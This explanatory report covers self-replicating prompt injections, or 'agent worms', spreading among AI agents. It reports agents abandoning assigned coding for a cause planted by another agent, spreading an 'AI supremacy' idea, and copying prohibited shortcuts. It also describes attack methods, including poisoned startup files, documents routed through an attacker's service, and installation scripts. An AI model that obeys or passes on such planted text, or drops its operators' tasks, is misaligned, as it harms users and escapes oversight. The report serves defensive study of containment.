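# Containing machine-speed spread through networks of AI agents

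## How one AI agent can infect another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as messaging, files or a shell (an interface for typed commands), and acts with little human input. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions and returns the results as more text. Much of what an agent reads now comes from other agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hand tasks to one another, work in teams on the same code and meet on social networks for AIs.

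An agent worm is a set of instructions that makes an agent pass those instructions on to other agents. Researchers also call it an infectious jailbreak, a prompt worm or a mind virus. An agent is infected if it has taken up the instructions and will pass them on, whether or not it does other harm. The worm is written in ordinary language and spreads through the channels that agents use for work. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attributes its spread to the trust that lets agents coordinate. By contrast, the program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) breaks into computers and copies itself there, much as older computer worms did, but it uses a language model to do so.

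### Why agents follow text that they should only read

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as if it were an instruction from its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a request for approval in a CV, and the model may act on it.

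Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything typed into the form as data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. Developers can make an injection less likely to work by training the model to favour its operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or screening for known attacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be curable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

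Some models resist infection well, though without a guarantee. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that frontier models were harder to infect than weaker ones, with some exceptions. But a worm can spread even if only some of the agents that read its message comply.

### How text outlives a session

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an agent's software has to save notes and reload them for the agent to be useful on long jobs. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, describe how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each installation has a folder of plain text files, including one for the agent's personality and one for its working rules. The software loads these two startup files into the prompt at every session, so anything written in them survives restarts. OpenClaw doesn't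 check who last changed them, and by default the agent can change them itself. If an outsider talks the agent into adding a line, that line will return at the next session with the operator's authority.

Other stores carry text less directly. Many assistants search an archive of emails or documents and paste the best matches into the prompt (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation), so a poisoned message can stay in the archive until a later question retrieves it. If several agents share the archive, the text also reaches agents that never saw the original message. Code repositories can also carry malicious text between agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, includes a demonstration called AgentHopper, in which a worm used repositories to persist and to spread among coding assistants.

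Text stored in an agent's files can affect the agent only when the agent reads it, which can happen at each heartbeat. A heartbeat is the scheduled interval at which an agent wakes, reads its files and messages, and acts without a person prompting it. In April 2026, OpenClaw's documentation gave a default of 30 minutes, or an hour for some accounts. According to a later OpenClaw guide, *Heartbeat migration*, the check is now an ordinary scheduled job that still runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval. The job's saved notes are added to the prompt at each run, and the agent can rewrite them. The standard job reports to the owner in a private message, so it doesn't by itself put text in front of other agents, but a job that posts to a group channel can do so twice an hour.

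### The infection cycle

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, break the spread of a worm into five steps:

1. Exposure: an attacker puts text into a channel or document that an agent processes.
2. Writing: the agent saves the text, or a paraphrase of it, in a file that persists.
3. Re-reading: the software later loads that file into the agent's prompt, for example at a heartbeat.
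4. Transmission: the agent, now acting on the text, sends out a message that contains it.
5. Replication: another agent reads the message and goes through the same steps.

Zha and Wang write the dangerous sequence as W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A, where ≺ means "comes before". W(f) is a write of attacker-influenced text to a file f, R(f) is a read that brings the contents of f back into the prompt, and A is a high-risk action such as messaging another agent or changing a configuration. The agent has permission for each of these operations and performs them routinely, so ordinary access controls miss the pattern. Zha and Wang call reading more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual view in computer security, because the text does nothing until a model reads it.

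The researchers tested the cycle on three open-source agent programs, whose names they withheld while disclosure to the developers was under way. In each program, one message from an account without special privileges infected a chain of three agents with no further human involvement. Another chain crossed from one program to another through a shared messaging channel. The two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small and no longer new. The tests therefore show that the design of these agents permits the cycle, but not how often it would succeed with a current frontier model.

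Agents summarise and paraphrase what they pass on, which hinders a worm because its instructions lose detail along the way. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five hops (a hop is one transmission from an infected agent to a new one) and found that this loss of meaning weakened the chains more than any other factor. It is not a dependable protection, however, because Zha and Wang produced text that survived summarising better.

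Researchers also differ on when to call an agent infected. Zhang and colleagues count an agent only if the attacker's text is in its startup file, the text takes effect at every new session, and the agent passes all of it on without further help from the attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a second model grade each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for signs that the agent had adopted the idea being spread, and counted only a 3. Neither method would count an agent that forwards a worm once and keeps no trace of it, although that agent may have infected a neighbour. Infection rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

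### One compromised agent, a worm, and a cascade

Prompt injection usually compromises only one agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that accompanied the survey of the same name, describes an experiment in which researchers hid an instruction in a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant followed the instruction, opened the video-call program Zoom and streamed pictures of the user. The harm to the user may be serious, but the instruction did not spread to any other agent, so disconnecting that one assistant would have ended the attack.

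Zhang and colleagues built an attack called AgentWorm and ran it on isolated private networks. A single message was enough to get the worm's instructions into an agent's startup file. The agent then followed them at each restart and offered them to every new agent it met in shared channels, with no further action by the attacker. Once a second agent carried the instructions, disconnecting the first would not have stopped the spread.

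Harm can also spread through agents that nobody has compromised. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how language models trade and let simulated agents make the same decisions in an artificial stock market. They then applied an outside shock the size of the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The price fell by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. Each agent independently sold as the price fell, which lowered the price that the others saw. When the agents acted at staggered times, the fall was 13.3%. The agents deepened the crash in all 15 versions of the market tested.

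Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise. They see it outside finance too, as when lawyers in good faith repeat an invented citation from an earlier filing. A defence that works by finding and isolating infected agents would find none in such a cascade. In the simulated market, an automatic freeze on orders combined with hard loss limits removed the effect, and both controls operated outside the model.

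Some cases are borderline between infection and copied behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one agent in a team of six programming agents a passion for whales and the task of spreading it. Other agents began discussing whales, started a whale-conservation project in place of their coding work and recorded it in their memory files. This counts as infection, even though they were persuaded more than commanded, because agents that started without the goal adopted it and recruited others to it. The researchers judge the risk from such ideas to be real but limited at present, partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

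### History: the demonstrations of 2024

Three studies from 2024 established the idea that one AI agent can infect another, all using models that are now old. In February, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept the images they received. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them give harmful answers within 27 to 31 rounds of chat. In March, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It spread between email assistants that stored an incoming message and later copied its instructions, along with the user's private data, into new emails to other assistants. The team ran everything on virtual machines on its own laptops, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise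 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II only as proof of feasibility. In October, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied infection within a single application, where agents with different jobs pass work down a line. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that did not copy itself struggled to get past two agents, while a self-copying one could travel the whole line. The study also found that GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than the older GPT-3.5 but carried it out more accurately once infected.

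Developers now look for such worms themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models, had found self-replicating prompt injections that agents copied into their emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated environment.

### Where spread can be interrupted

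A worm has to get through every step of the cycle, and defenders can block it at five points.

| Point | What a block achieves | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The worm reaches fewer new agents, or none | Rate limits (caps on how often an agent may send), circuit breakers (automatic halts once a measured quantity passes a threshold), quarantine (cutting off a suspected agent until someone has checked and cleaned it) |
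| Reading | The text never enters the next agent's prompt, or the agent does not follow it | Message filters, labels that mark other agents' messages as data, warnings |
| Storing | The text does not survive the session | Write protection for startup files, checks on what enters memory |
| Running | The agent cannot carry out the instructions with its tools | Sandboxes (isolated environments for tools), narrower permissions |
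| Access to the model | The agent stops working | Kill switches, by which a provider or operator stops agents, accounts or a whole model |

Monitoring is not in the table because it doesn't block anything by itself. It provides the signal that triggers a circuit breaker, a quarantine or a shutdown.

Blocking an infection at different points has different effects. Zha and Wang tested this in one of their three programs by switching off an agent's abilities. Removing only messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while removing only file writing stopped it from persisting but let it spread. Stopping both required removing both abilities, which left the agent unable to do its normal work. A block on sending messages therefore only delays the spread unless someone also cleans the files, because transmission can resume as soon as the block lifts.

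Cutting off access to a model stops every agent that depends on it, infected or healthy, regardless of what is in its files. This requires a provider that can refuse service. The computer worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* ran entirely on a local model, so there was no outside service to monitor or disable. A provider also can't cut off an agent whose model runs on its owner's hardware.

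## How fast infections spread between agents

An agent worm passes from host to host much as a disease does, and researchers describe its spread with the mathematics of epidemics. Computer security has borrowed these tools for decades. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a paper on ransomware, traces them from the disease model that Kermack and McKendrick introduced in 1927 to the models of computer viruses that Kephart and White published in the early 1990s. Four quantities set the course of an outbreak:

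- The contact rate (c) is the number of other agents that one infected agent reaches in a given period.
- The transmission probability (p) is the chance that such a contact infects a healthy agent.
- The time per hop (T) runs from the moment an agent becomes infected to the moment it infects another.
- The reproduction number (R) is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes in a population where nobody is yet infected or immune. It means little without a period, which may be an hour, a work cycle or the whole time the agent stays infected.

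### The equations and the threshold

Suppose that agents meet at random and that no infected agent ever recovers. Let i be the infected share of the population. Each infected agent makes c contacts per unit of time, a share 1 − i of those contacts is still healthy, and each healthy contact catches the worm with probability p. The infected share then grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = cp.

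This is the susceptible-infected model. While i is small, the factor 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Growth slows later because infected agents mostly reach others that already carry the worm. Without recovery, the worm eventually reaches every agent.

Now suppose that people or software clean infected agents at a rate γ, and that a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. The equation gains a second term:

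di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi.

At the start of an outbreak, i is close to zero, so the right-hand side is roughly (β − γ)i. The outbreak grows if β is larger than γ and dies out otherwise. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so one infected agent causes β/γ new infections in that time. This ratio is the reproduction number R, and the threshold for growth is R = 1.

An outbreak above the threshold levels off when di/dt = 0, with a share i* = 1 − 1/R of the agents infected. If R is 4, three quarters of the agents carry the worm at any moment during this plateau, although cleaning and reinfection keep changing which ones. If a share v of the agents is immune, R falls to R(1 − v), and the outbreak dies out once v exceeds 1 − 1/R.

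The reproduction number, R, determines whether an outbreak grows, but its speed also depends on the time per hop. If each infected agent causes R new infections after a time T and none afterwards, new infections double every T × ln 2/ln R. With R = 2, a worm's new infections double every minute if each hop takes a minute, and every day if each hop takes a day. Forecasters of human disease use the same relationship. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) computes doubling times from the growth rate of cases, and uses the interval between one infection and the next to turn case counts into a reproduction number.

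Gu and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind for their simulation of chatting agents. In each round, half of the agents ask a question and half answer, and only the agent that asks can infect its partner. If β is the chance of infection per conversation, an infected agent transmits at an average rate of β/2 per round, because it asks in only half of the rounds. The outbreak sustains itself if β > 2γ, where γ is the share of infected agents that recover each round. If the manipulated image infected every partner, defenders would have to clean half of the infected agents in every round to stop the outbreak.

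Under the same theory, a large population offers little protection, because the number of rounds needed to infect a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. Infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Gu and colleagues prove that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ will eventually bring the infection to zero, but they leave open how to build one.

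Agents in that simulation recover without intervention because each stores a limited number of images and discards the oldest. Startup files have no such limit. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected OpenClaw agents five times in 90 trials and found the worm's text still in the startup file every time. No agent removed it unprompted. For a worm like this, the recovery rate γ is close to zero until a person or a separate program removes the text.

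### What AgentWorm measured

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a transmission succeeds. An infected OpenClaw agent tried to infect a healthy one by sending it a link to a web page that held the instructions, a recommendation to install an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a chat message that contained the instructions. The team ran every combination of these three routes, three harmful tasks and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success if the second agent saved the instructions, ran the harmful task after a restart and passed the worm on. This happened in 63% of trials.

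Success rates varied by model, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Packages worked in 82% of trials, chat messages in 55% and links in 51%.

The 63% only approximates the transmission probability p. The infected agent had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight conversational turns in each. On the first attempt alone, success ranged from 22% to 62% across the models, so a worm that gets only one short exchange with each agent would spread less well. But a worm can spread even if its harmful task does not run. Agents based on Kimi-K2.5 often saved the instructions and blocked the task but still passed the worm on, so they transmitted it in 55% of trials, while only 40% counted as full successes.

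In the 90 chains that the team followed for up to five hops, the worm averaged 4.8 hops through packages, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through chat messages. Packages, at least, could probably have carried it further without the five-hop cap. A package or web page stays the same however many agents fetch it, but a model has to rewrite a chat message at each hop. In the chat chains, an order from a "coordinator" could soften into a suggestion from a peer, and only 74% of hops succeeded, compared with 96% for packages.

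### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then projected these results onto a population of 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per interaction cycle. Each infected agent would then infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle with Minimax-M2.5 and 2 with Kimi-K2.5.

The projection is easy to rework. Before any cleaning, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1 + 5p per cycle while nearly everyone is healthy. If operators clean a share g of the infected agents in each cycle, the factor becomes (1 + 5p)(1 − g). After conversion to continuous rates, the plateau lies at

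i* = 1 + ln(1 − g)/ln(1 + 5p).

| Share cleaned per cycle | Growth per cycle at the start | Share of agents infected at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9-fold to 4.9-fold | 95% to 97% |
| 50% | 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold | 37% to 58% |
| More than 67% (Kimi-K2.5) or 81% (Minimax-M2.5) | Below 1 | 0% |

The first two plateaus match the published ones. The last row follows from the same formula, but the paper does not draw that conclusion. In the paper's model, frequent cleaning alone can prevent an outbreak across the whole population if operators clean between two thirds and four fifths of infected agents in every cycle, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Cleaning that many agents may be feasible if a cycle lasts a day, but almost certainly is not if it lasts two minutes. The paper does not specify how long a cycle lasts in clock time.

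The five contacts per cycle are also an assumption. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, cleaning half of the infected agents each cycle would end the outbreak. The projection also assumes that agents mix at random, whereas real agents mostly deal with the same few partners, so many of their contacts would be with agents that already carry the worm. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice because real channels carry other traffic, some operators change the default settings and people may notice odd requests. The projection is best read as showing that, with several new contacts per cycle and little cleaning, even the most resistant of the five models would be far above the threshold at which an outbreak grows.

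### When contacts are scarce

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested spread through the contacts that arise in simulated everyday work. Each simulated person has a private assistant running on OpenClaw. The assistants cannot message each other and only read and write documents that their users exchange. A poisoned document contains instructions for an assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send every new document through the attacker's web service, which inserts a fresh copy of the instructions. This method solves the copying problem that weakened AgentWorm's chat messages, but it fails if the assistant cannot access outside websites.

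The largest simulations had 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three poisoned documents at the start. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An assistant infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, which is above the threshold. Yet the number of infections rose roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps.

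Limited exposure to infected documents slowed the spread more than assistants' resistance did. In the study's main, smaller simulations, a healthy assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that healthy assistants read were infected. This share also varied by model, because some infected assistants often failed to write the attacker's instructions into their next document.

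Transmission was also uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. A new worm can therefore die out by chance even when each infected assistant infects more than one other on average, and it can take off suddenly once it reaches a widely read document. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Including the infections those assistants passed on, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. An assistant whose memory has been cleaned can be exposed again because the document stays in circulation, so γ in the equations has to cover infected documents as well as infected agents.

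### Spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied spread that relies on one agent convincing another. In their first experiment, the one in which a team took up whale conservation, six coding agents shared a workspace for 30 turns each. The agent that started with the idea could only send messages. When it could write to all five other agents, harmless causes such as whale welfare spread with nearly every model. A harmful cause, AI supremacy over humans, spread with Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

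The first agent was responsible for much of this spread. When the researchers let it contact only one colleague, who alone could reach the rest, the idea usually spread no further than that colleague. The team experiment shows that one persistent agent can convert a small group, but it is weak evidence that converted agents go on to convert others.

The second experiment tested the chain reaction directly. In each meeting, two agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation, so the infection could survive only in an agent's files. Newly infected agents went on to meet a new set of healthy agents, and the process repeated. The number of meetings stayed fixed at each hop because the number of infected agents would otherwise have grown too fast to simulate. The share of meetings that produced an infection is an estimate of p.

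The researchers infer from this that the worm tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This is the same threshold as R = cp > 1, where c counts all the agents that an infected agent meets while infected.

The number of meetings needed to pass the threshold depends on where the text is stored. When worms that requested a specific action landed in the startup file, 55% of the next meetings led to a new infection, so two meetings were enough. When the text landed in another file, the figure was 17% and it took six meetings. The main reason for the lower rate was that agents with the text in another file failed to pass it on in 68% of their meetings, often because they never noticed it after waking. But 88% of infected agents had stored the text in the startup file.

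The message often changed as it spread. In chains of ten hops, some texts lost their ideology without any fall in the infection rate. A text about American dominance became a remark that agents depend on a certain type of processor and operating system, and a text about the rights of AIs kept only the custom of greeting the next agent. Such changes can defeat the attacker's purpose without slowing the spread.

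Worms that included an instruction to copy them word for word changed less as they spread. Four of these worms survived chains of 20 hops, and in a later test, some altered versions of two of them infected more agents than the originals. The chain kept only versions that had spread successfully, which is a simple form of natural selection. The result shows that a worm can improve by accident, but it doesn't show how often this would happen outside a laboratory, because the researchers deleted every file except the startup file between hops.

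An influence that carries no instruction to copy itself can fade as it spreads. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told one agent to love a three-digit number that made the model more likely to name a certain animal, such as the lion, as its favourite. The preference reached all six agents in a chain without any message mentioning the animal, but it weakened towards its normal level with each hop. Such a bias may do harm within a small team, but it lacks the steady transmission per hop that a large outbreak requires.

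In the chain experiment, the model behind an agent mattered as much as any other factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not spread the worms even when the researchers put a worm's text in its startup file. Instead, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, though less so when its startup file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability does not guarantee resistance. A population that mixes these models would have a reproduction number between the extremes, and a large enough share of resistant agents could bring it below one.

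However, a model that resists one malicious text may still be vulnerable to another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that its automated search needed 4,002 test jobs to find instructions that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of cost. By then, it had got past the second hop in about a fifth of runs. Stronger models seem to make a working worm harder to develop, but nobody has shown that they rule one out.

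### Why the worms failed on social networks

Conditions are close to ideal for a worm when two agents have nothing else to read. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a harder setting, a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They first let six agents fill it with posts and comments. A healthy agent then browsed the site, where the newest post contained the worm. If the agent saved the worm's instructions, the software wiped the agent's conversation, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let the agent post again. For the worm to keep spreading, that new post had to infect the next agent.

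Long automated searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced posts that could infect a first agent but none that infected a second, even when the requested action was harmless. Agents distrusted social media posts more than direct messages, and the other posts on the site influenced what they wrote. One infected agent was supposed to repeat a plain set of instructions for welcoming newcomers but instead published a post reflecting on existence.

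The one partial success relied on ordinary malware. The post persuaded agents to run an installation script, which overwrote their startup files with the worm. About 60% of transmissions succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but the team tested only a single hop from one agent to another. The simulated site was small, and agents may have held back because they recognised the same few names, so the test could understate the risk on a busier network.

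Data from the real Moltbook suggest the same. The researchers started with 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign that accounted for half of them. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that appeared intended to be replicated. Finally, they looked for other posts that repeated their links, names or wording.

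The researchers found attempts at spread, but none was very successful. In the clearest case, agents were invited to post in a particular forum, append the full invitation to all future posts and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted in near-perfect rhythm, probably under one person's control, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents did comply, but activity died away soon after the seven stopped, so the researchers see no sign that those agents spread the invitation further. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer. It offered an installation command that rewrote an agent's startup file, but other agents passed the command on in fewer than ten posts.

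This is the best evidence so far on a large public network of agents, and it suggests a reproduction number below one for the worms that people had released there by March 2026. But the search looked for explicit phrases in public posts, so it would have missed a subtler worm or one in private channels. Attackers also had little reason to build a good worm for Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent and flooding the site with spam is easier. Injection attempts were common, though, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours.

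The difference from AgentWorm is mostly due to the kind of contact. A worm that interacts with another agent for several turns, and can try again after a refusal, may succeed more than half the time. A post in a crowded feed almost never infected a second agent. The projection for 40,000 agents applies the high rate to every contact, so it describes agents in close conversation, not a social network.

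### How fast is "machine speed"?

The experiments offer little direct evidence that infections spread at "machine speed", in the sense of too fast for any human response, because none of them reports a doubling time in minutes or hours. Gu and colleagues measure spread in rounds of chat, Zhang and colleagues in interaction cycles, Papadopoulos and colleagues in hops, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* in scheduled steps.

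Zha and Wang come closest to a claim about clock time. They argue that the heartbeat is the main limit on speed, since an infected agent transmits the worm at its next scheduled turn. They write that a worm could compromise every reachable agent within minutes if heartbeats are frequent. But their results table lists only the number of hops, although its caption describes it as including times, so the claim about minutes is an inference from the software's design. At OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval of 30 minutes, a three-hop chain that waited for a heartbeat each time would take up to 90 minutes, or about 45 minutes on average if messages arrived at random times.

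The heartbeat limits only agents that wait for it. Many agents also respond as soon as a message arrives, which can make a hop much shorter. Zhang and colleagues give one example with clock times, in which an infected agent, Alice, sends the instructions to Bob at 14:32:50, and Bob edits its startup file 25 seconds later. A newcomer, Carol, greets the group at 14:34:10, and Bob sends Carol the instructions at 14:34:45. The two infecting messages are just under two minutes apart, and part of that time was spent waiting for Carol to appear. This is a single illustrative case, so it can't be used to estimate the average.

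The table below shows the times AgentWorm's projection would give if only the length of the cycle changed. It keeps the paper's assumptions of five contacts per cycle and 5% cleaning. The shorter time in each range is for Minimax-M2.5 and the longer one is for Kimi-K2.5.

| Length of a cycle | Doubling time at the start | Time to reach half the plateau among 40,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (agents answer at once) | 52 to 79 seconds | 13 to 20 minutes |
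| 30 minutes (agents wait for a heartbeat) | 13 to 20 minutes | 3.3 to 5 hours |
| 1 day (people exchange documents daily) | 10 to 16 hours | 7 to 10 days |

The two-minute case is extreme because an agent would have to find five new partners every two minutes and talk to each. With fewer contacts, spread would take longer in every case, and the contact rates seen on Moltbook and in shared documents suggest that most real outbreaks would be slower, if they grew at all.

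Even in the extreme case, an agent worm would spread more slowly than Slammer, the fastest conventional worm. Slammer hit the internet in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to measurements by David Moore and colleagues. It fitted into one small packet, which an infected machine sent to random addresses without waiting for a reply. An agent worm has to wait while a model reads a message, decides what to do, edits a file and writes to someone else. On these assumptions, its doubling time would be about six to nine times Slammer's if agents answered at once, and roughly 90 to 140 times Slammer's if they waited for a half-hourly heartbeat. The slower rate is closer to that of Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes.

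## How quickly a defence must react

The claim that people are too slow to stop an agent worm rests on three premises:

1. Infections multiply until something blocks them.
2. A block helps only if it takes effect within a limited time, which defenders can calculate.
3. People take hours or days to respond, which is longer than the time available.

If all three hold, only an automatic defence can contain an outbreak. The reaction time to compare is the time from an infection until a block takes effect, including the time to detect the infection, warn everyone who must act and activate the block.

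### Whether infections keep multiplying

A worm can keep growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which means a reproduction number above 1. Wang and Saxena apply this threshold to Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in the LivePI prompt-injection test, where 10.7% of attacks succeeded against it. Each infected agent would have to reach at least ten others like it for the worm to pass the threshold. With 20 contacts, the worm would have an 85% chance of causing an outbreak and would otherwise die out by chance.

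However, the number of contacts grows with time. An agent that carries the worm in its startup file and meets five new agents a day has met ten by the end of the second day. Resistant models therefore give defenders more time, but defenders still need a block.

Infections can also grow linearly instead of exponentially when agents have little contact, as in the document-sharing simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The main simulations lasted 10 to 20 time steps, and an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest ones and 4.6 in the busiest. With linear growth, a defence that reacts twice as late faces about twice as many infected agents, whereas with exponential growth the same delay squares the number, so an outbreak of 20 agents becomes one of 400.

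An outbreak may start without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose that one agent occasionally strays into a forbidden shortcut by accident and others then copy it. Control fails collectively if the behaviour spreads faster than agents correct themselves or defenders contain it. To test how readily agents copy, the researchers gave them half-finished jobs that were already heading towards a prohibited action and told them to continue. Agents carried out such actions in 40% to 95% of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. They were also more likely to carry out a harmful action when continuing a job this way than when asked for it directly.

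This experiment covers a single handover, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak. Their account implies, however, that making the first deviation rarer would not slow the spread once one occurs. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the spread multiplies among agents that constantly meet new partners, but not among agents that only occasionally share a file.

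### The 2003 model of Code Red

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how quickly defenders must react to contain an internet worm. They based their simulation on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in July 2001. In the simulation, each infected machine sends 10 probes a second to random internet addresses, and any probe that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it at once. The defence is ideal because every uninfected machine applies a block as soon as the defenders' reaction time has passed.

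The team called a defence completely effective if it held infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours, with 95% certainty. They required that certainty, rather than plan for the average outbreak, because a few lucky probes at the start can put a worm far ahead. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but more than 80% in the fastest 5% of outbreaks.

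The researchers compared two ways of blocking the worm. One blacklists the address of each infected machine so that other machines ignore it. The other filters out any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. Blacklisting worked only with a reaction time below 20 minutes, whereas filtering worked with a reaction time of up to about 2 hours.

The 20 minutes follow from how long an infected machine takes to find a victim. There are 2³² possible addresses, of which 360,000 belong to vulnerable machines, so about one probe in 11,930 succeeds. At 10 probes a second, the average wait for a new victim is

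2³²/(10 × 360,000) = 1,193 seconds,

or just under 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

A slightly slower defence lets the worm infect far more machines. Moore and colleagues write that with any reaction time above 20 minutes, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. The standard formula for the final size of an epidemic, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), gives a somewhat milder result. Here z is the share of machines that ever become infected and R is the reproduction number. The worm reaches 18% of machines if the reaction time is 10% over the limit, 58% if it is 50% over, and 80% if it is twice the limit.

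Filtering allows more time because the first infection that defenders detect gives them what they need to stop all later ones. Blacklisting an address stops only one machine, so defenders have to detect and block each newly infected machine within the same 20 minutes. With a filter, they can let the worm spread until it reaches n, the largest number of infections they are willing to accept. The time available is about ln n times the wait for one new victim. For 1% of the vulnerable machines, n is 3,600 and ln n is 8.2, which gives about 2.7 hours from a single infected machine. The published limit of 2 hours is shorter partly because the team planned for unusually fast outbreaks.

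Both limits shrink as the worm speeds up. At 100 probes a second, a defence must react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with filtering, to hold infections to 10%. The division above gives 2 minutes for blacklisting, so the published 3 minutes looks slightly too long. At 1,000 probes a second, even a filter must be active within 2 minutes.

The simulated Code Red also spread faster than the real one, doubling about every 14 minutes rather than about every 37, so defenders in 2001 would have had roughly 2.7 times as long to react. All of these limits assume that the block covers every path between machines, and the same team found that this coverage is as important as speed.

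### The same calculation for agents

In the AgentWorm projection by Zhang and colleagues, each infected agent meets five others per interaction cycle, and 63% of attempts succeed on average. One agent therefore infects 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 others per cycle, or one every 0.32 cycles. To stop the outbreak by isolating infected agents one at a time, defenders would have to isolate each agent within about a third of a cycle of its infection.

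The limit is the same if agents send all five messages at once when they wake, as long as they wake at different times. Isolation within a third of a cycle would then catch about two thirds of infected agents before they sent anything. The remaining third would infect 3.15 others each, for an average of one new infection per infected agent.

A shared filter that blocks the worm's text on every channel has more time to react. Before any defence acts, one infected agent becomes about 4 after one cycle, 17 after two, 71 after three and 297 after four. The worm reaches 400 of 40,000 agents (1%) after ln 400/ln 4.15 = 4.2 cycles.

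That figure and the projection both assume that a newly infected agent starts infecting others in the next cycle. If it starts immediately, growth compounds within each cycle and the worm reaches 400 agents after (ln 400)/3.15 = 1.9 cycles. The table converts these limits into clock time.

| Length of a cycle | Isolating agents one at a time: limit per agent | Shared filter, if new infections spread from the next cycle | Shared filter, if new infections spread at once |
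|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 1 hour | 19 minutes | 4.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
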